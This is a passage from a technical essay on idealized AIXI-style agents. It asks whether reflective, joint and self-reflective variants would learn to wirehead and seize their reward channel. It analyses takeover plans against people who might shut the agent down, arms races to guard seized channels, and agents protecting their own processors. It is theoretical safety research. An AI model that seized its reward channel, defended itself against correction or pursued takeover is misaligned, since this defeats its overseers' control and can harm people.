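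These theorems do not determine which equilibrium the agents reach. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), notes that two Thompson samplers need not learn to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, because always defecting is also an equilibrium. The outcome depends on their priors and on chance. In one-shot games, it also depends on the oracle. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano prove that for every Nash equilibrium of such a game, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it.

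### Would reflective AIXI still wirehead?

Leike and colleagues and Wyeth and colleagues do not discuss wireheading, so the answer is an inference from their definitions. Three features of AIXI lead to wireheading, and reflective AIXI keeps all of them:

- **Reward:** The agent still maximizes the discounted sum of the rewards in its percepts.
- **Separation:** Actions still come from outside the environment.
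- **Hypotheses:** Wyeth and colleagues prove that, for any reflective oracle, the class contains every probability distribution that an ordinary program can calculate to any desired precision. It therefore includes the world with the camera and the sheet of paper, and the world with a delusion box.

The first five of Cohen's six assumptions apply to reflective AIXI as they do to AIXI, because both agents learn and plan in the same way and have priors that favor short programs. Ring and Orseau's threshold for using a delusion box also applies, because its derivation uses only the range of the rewards and the probability that a box exists.

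Kusum's results further support the first of these assumptions, that the agent forms hypotheses at least as well as people do. They show that an ideal predictor with a reflective oracle can learn a rule that covers only part of a sequence, even if no program could generate the rest. "The reward is the number the camera sees" is one such rule, though Kusum's theorem covers prediction, not agents that act.

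A Bayes-optimal agent may still never discover that it can control the channel. Leike and colleagues illustrate the problem with two agents that play matching pennies without knowing the game. One repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the other always shows heads, which wins only a third of the time. The second agent could win every round by showing the opposite of the repeating pattern. It doesn't try, because its prior gives a very high probability to a world in which any deviation leads to a reward of 0 forever. Both agents act optimally given their beliefs, and neither gets evidence that would change those beliefs.

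The same can happen with a reward channel. Suppose again that honest work is worth 60 in total and control of the channel is worth 100. If the agent assigns a probability of more than 0.4 to the hypothesis that touching the channel ends all reward, it never touches the channel. Honest work does not change this probability, because both hypotheses predict the same rewards until the agent touches the channel. Ordinary AIXI has the same weakness, so the oracle does not make wireheading less likely here.

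A Thompson sampler would eventually try covering the camera. If it gives the proximal hypothesis a probability of 1/33, as AIXI does when that hypothesis is 5 bits longer than the distal one, it selects the hypothesis about once in 33 draws and then covers the camera, because that is the best plan if the hypothesis is true. If the hypothesis is 40 bits longer, as it might be for a chess player, the agent needs about a trillion draws on average, but unlike AIXI it does not consider how much reward it might lose by testing. The convergence theorem therefore suggests that, in a world where the agent can always take the channel and nothing else gives as much reward, it ends up collecting nearly all the reward the channel can provide. However, the theorem compares the agent only with the best it can still do, so if an early test permanently breaks the wire, a reward of 0 forever counts as optimal.

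### Two agents and one channel

Cohen's sixth assumption concerns only weaker opponents, but reflective AIXI may face a rival that is its equal.

Suppose two equally capable agents can each try to seize a channel worth 1. If only one tries, it gets the channel. If neither does, they share it. If both do, they fight, each has an even chance of winning, and the fight reduces each agent's payoff by $c/2$. The first agent's payoffs are as follows, with invented numbers.

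| | Rival seizes | Rival yields |
|---|---|---|
| Agent seizes | $(1-c)/2$ | 1 |
| Agent yields | 0 | 1/2 |

If a fight reduces the agents' combined reward by 0.5, seizing is worth 0.25 against a rival that seizes and 1 against a rival that yields. Yielding is worth 0 against a rival that seizes and 0.5 against one that yields, so both agents always seize. Each expects 0.25, half of what it would get if both yielded.

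If a fight costs 2, it leaves each agent with −0.5 on average, and seizing is no longer always best. The oracle must now find a consistent answer, just as it did for the liar program. Suppose it told each agent to seize with probability 0.4. Seizing would then be worth 0.4 and yielding 0.3, so the oracle would have to tell them to seize every time. If it told them to seize with probability 0.6, seizing would be worth 0.1 and yielding 0.2, so it would have to tell them never to seize. At a probability of 0.5, both choices are worth 0.25 and the answer is consistent. Each agent seizes half the time, and they fight a quarter of the time. (The payoffs can be rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, as the theorems require, without changing the agents' choices.)

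When the loss $c$ from a fight is above 1, each agent seizes with probability $1/c$, and both agents are better off when fights are more destructive. If $c$ is 10, each seizes a tenth of the time, they fight once in a hundred games, and each has an expected reward of 0.45.

When the loss from a fight is greater than 1, there are two other equilibria, in which one agent always seizes and the other always yields. A reflective oracle can produce either of them if the agents run different programs. If they run the same program, they make the same oracle query and get the same probabilities, so only the symmetric equilibrium is possible.

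The symmetric equilibrium looks fragile because it requires the two choices to be exactly equal in value. Dean Foster and Peyton Young used this to argue that rational players cannot learn to predict each other. If each reward includes a small random amount drawn from a continuous range, exact ties almost never happen, so nobody randomizes, and a predictable player can be exploited. Wyeth and colleagues reply that the class of programs is countable, so it does not allow arbitrary real-valued disturbances. The oracle also determines how programs that never finish are completed, which gives it enough influence over the values to make them exactly equal.

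If control of the channel can change at every step, the threat of retaliation can also sustain sharing. Suppose that the channel pays 1 per step, a fight costs 0.5, and both agents share until one of them seizes, after which both always seize. With a discount factor of 0.99, sharing forever is worth 50 to each agent, while seizing once and fighting from then on is worth about 26. Sharing is therefore an equilibrium, as it is for any discount factor of at least 2/3. But always seizing is also an equilibrium, and the convergence theorems do not determine which one the agents will reach. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, agents that also predict their own actions can reach forms of cooperation that Nash equilibrium excludes.

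Protecting a reward channel can turn into an arms race. Suppose two agents have each seized a channel and face the usual 0.01 risk of losing it at every step. Either can spend ten unrewarded steps building guards. If only one does, its risk falls to 0.001 and the other's rises to 0.02, because the guards take resources that the other needs. If both do, the guards cancel out and the risks stay at 0.01. The values are about 50 each if neither builds, 74 for a lone builder and 37 for its rival, and 41 each if both build. Building is better whatever the rival does, so both agents build and end up worse off than if neither had.

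None of this protects people, who do not have a reflective oracle and may be much weaker opponents. If the channel is worth 1 and each side loses 0.5 by fighting over it, two equally strong opponents gain nothing on average from a fight. An agent that wins nine fights in ten gains 0.4 on average, so it seizes the channel whether or not people resist.

### Where the missing probability goes

Completion also changes how the agent models its own death. The oracle completes every environment, so no missing probability remains to be interpreted as death. The agent can still consider worlds in which the machine breaks and the reward is 0 forever, but only as explicit hypotheses.

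If a program sometimes stops printing percepts, the oracle now determines which percepts follow. The rest of this paragraph is an inference from the definition, applied to the idle-or-protect example. Suppose one program has a 0.01 chance of stopping at each step. If the oracle assigns this probability to a percept with reward 1, the agent sees no danger and idles. If the oracle assigns it to a percept with reward 0, and the program prints nothing after such a percept, the oracle may also assign a reward of 0 at every later step, which makes protecting the better choice. The definition allows both assignments, so whether the agent guards against this risk depends on the oracle.

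Shifting the reward range no longer makes the agent seek death, because no policy can shorten the stream of percepts.

### What the oracle does not solve

Reflective AIXI is far beyond any real machine. By the tenth question on its list, the search for a limit-computable oracle has about $10^{30}$ candidates, and no finite amount of searching reveals how accurate its current answers are. Wyeth and Hutter call the agent's unlimited computation a serious limitation and say that it makes the agent's attitude to improving itself unclear. An agent with unlimited computation has no reason to seize hardware in order to think better, but a real machine might have that motive for gathering resources.

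The results on games also require all players to use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify. They speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind. Two AI systems from competing developers fit neither description, so they might not reach the equilibrium of the channel game.

The agent still cannot foresee changes to its own code. Its hypotheses now include worlds with a machine that behaves exactly as it does, whereas AIXI could consider only approximate copies. But its value formula, like AIXI's, leaves out changes to the agent's code, so the agent would guard its wire against damage but not its own processor.

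With two agents, a rival can exploit this blind spot. Each agent treats the other as part of its environment, so it can consider worlds in which someone damages the other's processor and changes its choices, but it cannot consider the same damage to itself. This suggests that each agent could plan an attack on the other's code that the other would not foresee. The equilibrium theorems do not cover such attacks because they assume that every player keeps its policy.

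## Whether joint AIXI learns that it controls its reward

Reflective AIXI can consider worlds that contain agents as capable as itself, but it still treats its own actions as coming from outside those worlds. The most direct way to remove this separation is to have the agent predict its actions the same way it predicts its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call such an agent joint AIXI in their paper on embeddedness, and note that researchers usually assume the design fails but have not proved it. They test it in an environment where the agent completely controls its reward. The only thing to learn there is that it has this control, which a wireheading agent would have to learn first.

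### One sequence for actions and percepts

AIXI's hypotheses take the actions as input and print percepts. Joint AIXI's hypotheses print the whole history, $a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots$, as a single string. Let $\xi_U$ be the weighted mixture of all lower semicomputable semimeasures $\nu_i$ over such strings. After a history $h$ and an action $a_t$, joint AIXI's forecast of the next percept is

$$\xi_U(e_t\mid ha_t)=\sum_i \frac{w_i\,\nu_i(ha_t)}{\xi_U(ha_t)}\;\nu_i(e_t\mid ha_t).$$

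The fraction is the current weight of hypothesis $i$. It includes the probability that the hypothesis gave to both the agent's actions and its percepts, so choosing an action changes the weights. Joint AIXI picks the policy with the highest expected reward under these forecasts. Wyeth and Hutter describe this as a form of evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action partly by what it reveals about the world.

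An invented example shows that evidence from an agent's own actions can push it toward wireheading or away from it. Suppose two worlds are equally likely. In the open world, nobody guards the reward channel, so seizing it earns 1, and a machine like the agent does so with probability 0.9. In the guarded world, an attempt to seize it earns nothing, and the machine tries with probability 0.1. Honest work earns 0.6 in both. For AIXI, seizing is worth 0.5, so it works honestly. Joint AIXI counts its own attempt as evidence for the open world, whose probability rises to 0.9. Seizing is then worth 0.9, so it seizes the channel. If we swap the two probabilities, seizing is worth only 0.1 to joint AIXI, so it works honestly.

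This effect disappears if every hypothesis consists of a separate policy and environment with independent weights. Wyeth and Hutter show that the forecasts then match those of ordinary AIXI up to a constant factor. But *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that, under a simplicity prior, the agent's policy and its environment always carry information about each other, because a world with similar parts has a shorter description.

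Joint AIXI's hypotheses can also include action corruption, since a program can print the actions of a damaged machine. By inference, however, this does not give the agent a reason to protect itself. Suppose that at each step there is a 0.01 risk that its output gets stuck at 0 for good, and that the reward is 1 whenever it outputs 1. A plan to output 1 at every step rules out, step by step, all the hypotheses in which the output is already stuck. The agent therefore values idling at 100, although idling is really worth about 50, and it values ten unrewarded steps of protective work at only 90. It can describe the damage, but it plans as though each of its future choices will take effect. (An agent that forecasts its own future choices plans differently.)

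### A reward that copies the action

The test environment has two actions, 0 and 1, and no observations. The reward equals the action just taken. AIXI learns this whatever actions it takes. If this environment has a weight of 1/1024 in AIXI's mixture, the probability that AIXI assigns to the whole sequence of rewards never falls below 1/1024. AIXI can therefore assign the correct reward a probability of 0.9 or less at most 65 times, because a 66th time would push the product of these probabilities below that limit.

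Joint AIXI has no such lower bound. Its choices are harder to compute than anything in its hypothesis class, so the usual convergence theorem, which requires a member of the class to generate the history, doesn't apply. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions. They prove that for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the whole reward sequence goes to zero, even though each reward copies the action before it.

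Only the probability of the entire sequence goes to zero, so the agent need not come to expect the wrong reward. The probability it gives to the correct next reward fails to converge to 1, meaning that it falls short of 1 by at least some fixed amount infinitely often. The result comes from a theorem about prediction in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011). The paper adds that, on the sequence it constructs, the probability given to the correct bit also stays above some positive constant.

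Their proof relies on programs that stop printing:

1. Choose a number $n$ and start with an empty string. Run a program that approximates the mixture's probabilities from below. Whenever one of the two possible continuations reaches a probability above $2^{-n}$, append the other bit.
2. Each added bit uses up at least $2^{-n}$ of probability, so the process stops after at most $2^n$ bits. At that point, the two continuations together have a probability of at most $2^{1-n}$.
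3. The finished string itself is much more likely, because a program needs only the number $n$ to print it. Encoding $n=32$ takes about 10 bits, so the string has a probability of roughly $2^{-10}$, while its continuations have at most $2^{-31}$. Nearly all the weight is on programs that have nothing more to print.
4. Join such strings together for suitable values of $n$, and use the resulting bits as the actions, with each reward repeating its action. Every program that stopped after a given bit has a counterpart that prints the action and stops before the reward. These counterparts keep a fixed share of the weight, so at infinitely many steps the mixture leaves that share unassigned.

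The missing part of the forecast is therefore the measure loss, which Martin and colleagues interpret as the probability of death. Under this interpretation, joint AIXI on such a sequence repeatedly suspects that pressing the button will end its percepts, although nothing threatens the agent.

### Consequences for wireheading

The theorem does not show that joint AIXI would fail to wirehead. Wyeth and Hutter point out that a deployed agent chooses its own actions, and that its policy may never produce the adversarial sequence. They do not know whether joint AIXI learns to behave well in reasonable environments.

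The harmful sequences cannot be computable, which has a consequence they do not discuss. If the agent eventually presses 1 at every step, its whole history becomes a computable sequence, and the ordinary convergence theorem guarantees that its forecasts converge to 1. An agent that has settled into wireheading therefore learns that it works. The failure is possible only if the agent keeps varying its actions in a way that no program could reproduce.

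Even a poor forecast might be enough to make the agent press 1. Suppose it assigns probability 0.5 to receiving a reward of 1 after pressing 1 and almost none after pressing 0, with the rest of the probability missing. If it cares only about the next reward, it still presses 1. The forecast matters more when the agent has another way to get reward. If honest work reliably gave a reward of 0.6, this agent would choose the work, even though pressing 1 actually gives a reward of 1.

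The effect on channel protection depends on how long the shortfall lasts. If it affects only the next step, by the same amount for every action, it reduces the values of idling and protecting in the same proportion and doesn't change the agent's choice. A shortfall that the agent expected at every step would work like a lower discount factor, and a large enough one would make protection not worthwhile. The theorem shows only that large shortfalls occur infinitely often, and they could still become extremely rare.

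Wyeth and Hutter also describe a variant whose weights depend only on how well each hypothesis predicted the percepts, not the actions. They show that its mixture dominates AIXI's, so this variant learns the copying environment whatever the agent does. The failure therefore comes from letting the agent's actions change the weights, not just from using hypotheses that predict both actions and percepts.

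### Normalization

Solomonoff's normalization rescales the forecasts so that they sum to one. If the mixture gives 0.45 to reward 1 and 0.0001 to reward 0, the normalized forecasts are about 0.9998 and 0.0002. Lattimore and colleagues prove that the normalized predictor eventually learns any computable rule that correctly predicts some bits of a sequence, even if the other bits follow no pattern.

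In the proof, we take each program that breaks the rule and cut its output at the first mistake. The mistake marks the end of the string, so the program becomes a self-contained description of that string. Along any infinite sequence, the total weight of self-contained descriptions becomes negligible compared with the weight of all programs that print the sequence so far. The wrong bit's share of the probability therefore tends to zero. This also holds before normalization, so the ordinary mixture's only long-run error in the copying environment is the probability it leaves unassigned. The forum post *two questions about solomonoff induction* makes a similar point about the theorem, that the mixture learns to do the right thing, but in a subtle sense.

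From this, Wyeth and Hutter derive that the normalized probability joint AIXI assigns to the percept that actually arrives converges to 1 for every sequence of actions. The result requires that the environment is deterministic, belongs to AIXI's class and never stops sending percepts. It covers the copying environment, including the actions that make the original version fail.

Three limits affect what this implies for reward seizure:

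- **Time:** Lattimore and colleagues prove no rate of convergence. They leave open whether the total error has a bound that depends on the complexity of the rule. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that learned about its channel after 10,000 steps would learn too late to gain much from its starting point.
- **Randomness:** Nobody has extended the theorem to environments that respond at random, and Wyeth and Hutter consider an extension unlikely. A button that pays 90% of the time is therefore outside its scope, and so is the 0.01 risk that makes channel protection worthwhile in the running example.
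- **Endings:** As in the earlier table, an agent that normalizes sees no danger in missing probability and idles. It can still guard against dangers that its hypotheses represent as rewards of 0.

The change that guarantees joint AIXI will learn to predict its reward in this environment thus removes one of its reasons to protect it.

### Building a competitor from the predictor's own forecasts

With a reflective oracle, the predictor also learns random rules. Kusum proves this by comparing the reflective predictor with a corrected copy of itself.

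The rule may cover only part of the sequence. For every history, it gives a lower bound $l$ and an upper bound $u$ on the probability that the next bit is 1. In the copying environment, both bounds equal the action just taken when the next bit is a reward. When the next bit is an action, the bounds are 0 and 1, so the rule allows anything. Let $p$ be the predictor's own forecast. The comparison hypothesis uses

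$$\nu(1\mid h)=\max\{\,l(h),\ \min\{p(h),\,u(h)\}\,\}.$$

It keeps the predictor's forecast if it lies within the bounds and otherwise moves it to the nearest bound. In the copying environment, it gives the same forecast as the predictor for every action and always predicts the reward correctly.

The predictor's class contains this hypothesis, because a program with access to the oracle can calculate the predictor's forecasts to any precision and then correct them. By dominance, the hypothesis can outperform the predictor by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length in bits of the program that states the rule, plus a constant. Suppose this limit is 100 bits. The corrected copy gains one bit each time the predictor gives the correct reward a probability of 0.5, so this can happen at most 100 times. It gains about 0.152 bits when the probability is 0.9, which can happen at most 657 times.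 The probability that the predictor gives the correct reward must therefore converge to 1 on every sequence that obeys the rule.

The same argument doesn't work for the ordinary mixture. Its conditional forecasts are in general only limit-computable, so a hypothesis built from them may not belong to the class that the mixture dominates. Kusum's results leave the random case open for the ordinary predictor.

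The conditions for the two cases differ:

| | Deterministic rule | Random rule |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | A program that, for every history, predicts the next bit or abstains | A program that decides where the rule applies and calculates the probabilities there to any precision |
| The sequence | Obeys the rule wherever it makes a prediction | Comes from a probability law that agrees with the rule at every history that can occur |
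| The other bits | Arbitrary | Arbitrary within such a law |
| The result | Forecasts of the correct bit converge to 1 on every such sequence | Forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability 1 |

In both cases, the rule must make infinitely many predictions along the sequence. The predictor would therefore still learn that a button gives a reward 90% of the time, even if someone chose the actions knowing all its past forecasts. This requires that the person not know in advance which presses will be rewarded, because the probability of a reward after a press would then no longer be 0.9.

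Kusum also bounds the errors in the random case. If the rule and the constant together take 100 bits, the expected number of forecasts that miss by more than 0.1 is at most about 3,500. The bound is much weaker for the small risks that matter for protection. To distinguish a risk of 0.01 from one of 0.001, the predictor's error must be below about 0.0045, and the bound allows about 1.7 million errors larger than that. This is an upper limit, and actual learning may be much faster. But the theorem needs a risk that the predictor can observe repeatedly, such as brief interruptions of the signal, so it gives no useful limit for a single permanent interruption.

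A further result, on calibration, needs no rule. On every sequence, if the predictor makes forecasts in a given range often enough, the proportion of 1s among those bits eventually comes close to that range. For an agent, however, this proportion would average over actions and rewards together, so errors about one could cancel errors about the other.

Kusum's paper is about prediction, so its theorems cover only the bits that actually occur, but an agent must also compare actions that it does not take. Suppose an agent in the copying environment has always pressed 0 and received 0. The rules "the reward equals the action" and "the reward is always 0" both fit this history, so the predictor can satisfy the theorem while predicting a reward of 0 for pressing 1. The agent would then never press 1, even though it has complete control of its reward channel. The normalized version of joint AIXI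 has the same gap, because its theorem also covers only the percepts that follow the actions the agent takes.

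## Agents that are uncertain about their own future actions

Joint AIXI chooses all its later actions in advance, but an agent can instead be designed to predict them. Such an agent can foresee its own mistakes, which gives it a reason to protect its hardware as well as its reward signal. It can also doubt that it will finish a plan it starts, and this doubt may keep it from seizing the reward channel.

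### An agent that forecasts its own policy

In 2023, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, defined an agent of this kind, called Self-AIXI. AIXI finds its next action by searching through all its possible later actions, whereas Self-AIXI searches only over the next one. It has the usual mixture $\xi$ over environments and a second mixture $\zeta$ over the policies that it might itself be following:

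$$\zeta(a_t\mid h)=\sum_{\pi}\omega(\pi\mid h)\,\pi(a_t\mid h).$$

The weight $\omega(\pi\mid h)$ of a policy rises when that policy predicts the agent's actions well. Self-AIXI then takes the action

$$\pi_S(h)=\arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a),$$

where $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$ is the expected discounted reward if the agent takes $a$ now and its later actions follow the forecast $\zeta$.

The agent can start with a poor forecast of its own actions and still improve. By its own estimate, each action it picks is at least as good as the one it forecast, so its history shows a policy that keeps making small improvements. Once $\zeta$ has learned to predict these improvements, picking the best next action amounts to looking two steps ahead, and repeating the process extends the horizon further. Game-playing programs such as MuZero learn similarly, by training to predict the moves their own search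 recommends.

Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI in the sense that the expected difference between its policy's value and the highest possible value goes to zero, with both values calculated using the agent's own beliefs about the environment. An experienced Self-AIXI therefore could not keep passing up a large gain that AIXI would take. We can infer that most of what holds for AIXI and its reward channel would also hold for Self-AIXI, if the theorem's assumptions are true.

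There are two main assumptions. The first is that the class of policies in $\zeta$ contains Self-AIXI's own policy. Catt and colleagues left the choice of such a class to future work, and a reflective oracle has since provided one. The second, which is disputed, is a condition they call "sensible off-policy".

### The disputed condition

The proof has to get from good single steps to a good policy. Let the shortfall be the gap between the best possible value and the value of the agent's policy, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let $\beta$ be the most that the agent can expect to gain by changing only its next action. If the condition holds, the expected shortfall is below

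$$\frac{\beta}{1-\gamma(1+\alpha)}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\alpha$ limits how much larger the shortfall may be after the worst next action than after the action the agent takes. The formula works only if $\gamma(1+\alpha)$ is below 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, $\alpha$ must be below about 0.0101, so on average the shortfall after the worst action may be only about 1% larger than after the action taken. With the same discount factor and an $\alpha$ of 0.005, a possible one-step gain of 0.0001 allows a total shortfall of about 0.02.

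The condition therefore concerns what the agent would do after actions that it doesn't take. Catt and colleagues conjecture that it holds except in some exotic classes of environments. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, calls it "reasonable off-policy" and objects that it is inscrutable and "essentially assumes the conclusion". Later evidence supports Wyeth's objection. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, the condition fails for Solomonoff mixtures, the universal mixtures on which AIXI is based.

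### The robot in the radioactive room

Wyeth proposes an agent of his own, self-reflective AIXI. Like joint AIXI, it has a single mixture $\xi$ over whole histories of actions and percepts. Like Self-AIXI, it plans only one step ahead:

$$a_t^*\in\arg\max_{a_t}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Big[\sum_{i\ge t}\gamma_i r_i\ \Big|\ h\,a_t\Big].$$

The mixture predicts the agent's later actions along with its percepts. The mixture's hypotheses are programs with access to a reflective oracle, and the agent's policy is also such a program. The mixture's forecasts therefore converge along the history the agent actually experiences. Nobody has been able to prove this for joint AIXI.

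Wyeth uses an example credited to Samuel Alexander to show why it is useful for an agent to forecast its own actions. A robot is cleaning up a nuclear disaster site, and in some rooms radiation can flip bits in its hardware and make it misbehave, which is called action corruption. AIXI would keep going back into such a room, each time planning to behave properly. Wyeth explains that AIXI never learns to predict its own decisions because it plans them.

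The record of past actions helps explain the mistake. Suppose the robot chooses to lift a fuel rod, a bit flips, and it drops the rod. The record then contains the action "drop" followed by a low reward. AIXI already expected a low reward after dropping a rod, so it learns nothing new about the room. When it next considers going in, it assumes it will lift the rod.

Suppose, as an invented example, that work in the corridor yields 0.6 per step, correct work in the room yields 1, and a mistake there yields 0. If radiation causes a mistake half the time, the room yields 0.5 per step on average. AIXI expects 1 and enters the room. After enough visits, self-reflective AIXI predicts that half of its actions in the room will be mistakes, so it stays in the corridor.

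Wyeth represents the corruption as a function $f$ that turns the action the agent selects into the action that occurs, and may depend on the whole history. If $f$, the environment and the policy are all programs with access to the oracle, the agent learns to predict correctly along its actual path. If $f$ also has some fixed chance of producing each action at every step, the agent's estimates converge to the true values for all actions, because the faults make it try every action.

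He also responds to the overheating game, in which a machine loses if it computes so much that it overheats. He thinks the original game is a poor test because an approximation of AIXI that controls its own computations can learn how they affect the temperature. He suggests a harder version, in which the heat makes the hardware take actions that the agent didn't select and that AIXI wouldn't learn to predict.

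Wyeth and Hutter had already devised a different remedy, which Wyeth now calls hardened AIXI. At every step, this agent recalculates which actions it really selected and treats any later change to them as part of the environment. The two remedies differ when the corruption is systematic. Suppose the wires of two buttons are crossed, and one button sets the reward to 1. Hardened AIXI can learn to select the wrong button in order to press the right one, while self-reflective AIXI always selects the button it wants and so presses the other. Wyeth finds this acceptable because, in his view, a decision theory should identify the action an agent wants when it has control.

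### A reason to guard the processor

Wyeth does not discuss reward channels in connection with the robot, so the rest of this paragraph is an inference. An agent that has seized its reward channel still depends on its own hardware to keep the signal at 1. Self-reflective AIXI can predict that a damaged processor will stop doing this, so it counts the damage as lost reward.

In the idle-or-protect example, suppose the 0.01 risk per step is entirely the risk that the agent's output gets stuck at 0. Joint AIXI did not account for this risk and valued idling at 100. Self-reflective AIXI conditions only on its next action and predicts its later ones. It values idling at about 50, which is correct, and protection at about 74, provided it has learned the risk and expects to complete the ten steps of work.

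When the wire and the processor each contribute half of the risk, AIXI guards only the wire, while self-reflective AIXI guards both. Spending ten steps on each component, which cuts that component's risk to a tenth, raises the value of the agent's future from 50 to about 64. Hardened AIXI should have a similar motive, because it treats a faulty processor as an environment that does not respond to its choices.

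Self-reflective AIXI thus has reason to protect itself against more dangers than AIXI does, including some that only affect its choices. Ring and Orseau's modifiable agent had a similar motive, but its formula included the program that the environment would return, whereas self-reflective AIXI has to learn about its failures. It can learn from brief errors like the robot's, which it survives and remembers. For permanent failures, it depends on its prior and its record of smaller faults.

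### Sink or swim

An agent's predictions about its own actions can also prevent it from seizing its reward. Wyeth illustrates the problem with an example he credits to a researcher who writes as Diffractor. An agent wants to get from one island to another, but it would much rather stay where it is than drown. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink.

The best policy is to jump in and swim, and AIXI would follow it because it plans both actions together. An agent that only forecasts its second action may overestimate its probability of sinking and stay on the shore. If it never jumps, it never learns that it would have swum. The condition in the Self-AIXI proof rules this out by requiring, in effect, that the agent already knows it would swim.

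The same reasoning applies to a takeover of the reward channel. Suppose staying put is worth 0.5, a finished takeover is worth 1, and an abandoned one is worth 0, perhaps because people notice the attempt and shut the agent down. If the agent assigns probability $p$ to finishing, starting is worth $p$, so the agent starts only if $p$ is above 0.5.

This uncertainty affects long plans the most. If the agent expects to continue the takeover at each later step with probability 0.99, and to abandon it otherwise, it starts only if at most 68 steps remain after the first, since $0.99^{68}$ is about 0.505 and $0.99^{69}$ is just under 0.5. With a probability of 0.999, the limit is 692 steps. AIXI would start in all of these cases.

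The agent's doubt that it would finish a takeover is weak protection for people, because the doubt is mistaken. Once the takeover has started, abandoning it is worth 0 and continuing is worth more than 0, so the agent continues at every step unless something corrupts its actions. Anything that gets it past the first step, such as a random fault, is therefore enough to make it continue. The doubt may also fade without any takeover, because if the agent has completed many other long projects, the simplest description of its behavior is probably that it finishes what it starts.

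*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) builds such random steps into the design. In its version of Self-AIXI, the agent takes a random action with a small probability $\tau$ at each step. Kim and Lee prove, without assuming the disputed condition, that the agent's policy comes within a small margin of the best possible one, provided that its class of environments contains the true environment and its class of policies contains its own policy. The random steps let the agent observe what it does after unusual actions, so it eventually corrects false forecasts of its own behavior.

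They also give figures for a related agent, AIQI, which predicts its own future reward directly and has no model of its environment. For its value to be within $\varepsilon$ of the best, its exploration rate should be at most $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/10$. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is one random action in 10,000. If there are ten possible actions, the agent takes any particular one at random about once in 100,000 steps.

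By inference, both agents would eventually take over the channel in the illustration if the opportunity lasted, because an agent that stays put forever falls short by 0.5. AIQI would do so even though it never represents a reward channel. As with Thompson sampling, the guarantee covers only what the agent can still achieve, so the agent may stay put if an early random step makes the takeover permanently impossible.

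### Why the self-trust theorem fails

Wyeth tried to replace the disputed condition with a more transparent one. If self-reflective AIXI were certain of its environment and that it would keep following its own rule, its estimates would satisfy the equations that define an optimal policy. His theorem was supposed to show that near-certainty is enough in a deterministic environment. For every margin $\varepsilon$, there would be a $\delta$ such that an agent that assigns probability at least $1-\delta$ to the true environment and its own rule comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best value.

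He has since marked the theorem as "currently broken". The proof replaces the agent's estimates with those of the best policy one step at a time, but the estimates for actions the agent doesn't take can be too low. He thinks oracles that favor cooperative solutions might repair the theorem, but doubts it is true as stated.

The takeover illustration shows how this can happen, though the details are an inference. Suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.99 to a correct description of itself, which implies that it never starts a takeover. To evaluate starting one, the agent must condition on having started, which rules out the correct description. Only the other 1% of its beliefs remains, and under these, an agent that starts a takeover may finish it only three times in ten. Starting is then worth 0.3, less than the 0.5 for staying put, so the agent stays put and confirms the description.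 It would do the same if it gave the description a probability of 0.9999.

Wyeth raises a similar worry about an agent that reads its own source code. The agent might become almost certain of what it will do, and would then have to evaluate actions it considers very unlikely. Its calculations never involve division by zero, because the mixture gives every finite history a positive probability. What happens as some of these probabilities approach zero is an open problem.

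If the theorem had held, an agent with enough trust in itself would have been as ready as AIXI to seize the reward channel. Without the theorem, no general result rules out an agent that understands itself almost perfectly but never starts to seize the channel.

### Planning a fixed number of steps

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* includes agents between these extremes. A $k$-step planner chooses its next $k$ actions together, as AIXI does, and uses its self-forecast for later actions. The paper proves, without the disputed condition, that such agents come arbitrarily close to the best response to their own beliefs if the planning horizon grows without limit. The result still requires that the agent's mixture dominates the true world, including the agent itself.

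A longer planning horizon reduces the hesitation. In the example with a probability of 0.99 per step, an agent that plans 50 steps together starts a takeover with up to 117 steps remaining after the first, instead of 68. But Wyeth points out that an agent cannot foresee the corruption of actions it plans in advance, so with a longer horizon it overlooks more of its own failures.

In the case where the agent's output may get stuck, this means that the agent stops protecting itself once it plans more than about 145 steps together. The calculation is again an inference. An agent that plans 100 steps together ignores the danger for those 100 steps. It values idling at about 82 and protection at about 87, so it still protects itself. At 200 steps, it values idling at about 93 and protection at about 89, so it idles.

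| Planning rule | The agent's later actions | Does it foresee its own errors? | Can self-doubt stop a long plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All steps together | Chosen in advance | No | No |
| $k$ steps together | Chosen for $k$ steps, then forecast | Only after $k$ steps | Yes, if the plan takes more than $k$ steps |
| One step | Forecast | Yes | Yes |

Horizon length therefore has opposite effects on the two halves of the reward-seizure conclusion here. A longer horizon makes the agent more willing to begin a takeover but less careful with its own hardware afterwards.

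### A prior over whole worlds

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, each hypothesis is a complete world, called a universe. A universe is a program that generates the agent's actions and percepts together, and it may contain other agents that make predictions about this agent. The agent gives simpler universes more weight, and after each action and each percept it updates its beliefs about which universe it inhabits.

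The paper describes these agents as acting as if their actions decided which universe they live in. When the universes are deterministic, an action rules out every universe in which the agent would have acted differently. The agent takes the action that leaves the most rewarding set of universes, and its next percepts then rule out some of those.

An agent inside one of its own hypotheses again needs an oracle. This can be the reflective oracle or a new device, the reflective universal inductor, which answers queries about the probabilities that the agent's own mixture assigns. The paper proves that the inductor exists, but all agents that use it must have the same prior, and each agent can consult it only a limited number of times per action. The agent therefore cannot plan all future steps together and is limited to $k$-step planning. By the reasoning above, such an agent can always foresee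 its own failures beyond its planning horizon.

The new device also leaves out the probability of programs that never finish, whereas a reflective oracle assigns it to some output. Designers would therefore again have to decide whether to treat the missing probability as death or as ignorance, and the agent's willingness to protect itself could depend on their decision.

### Agents that recognize each other

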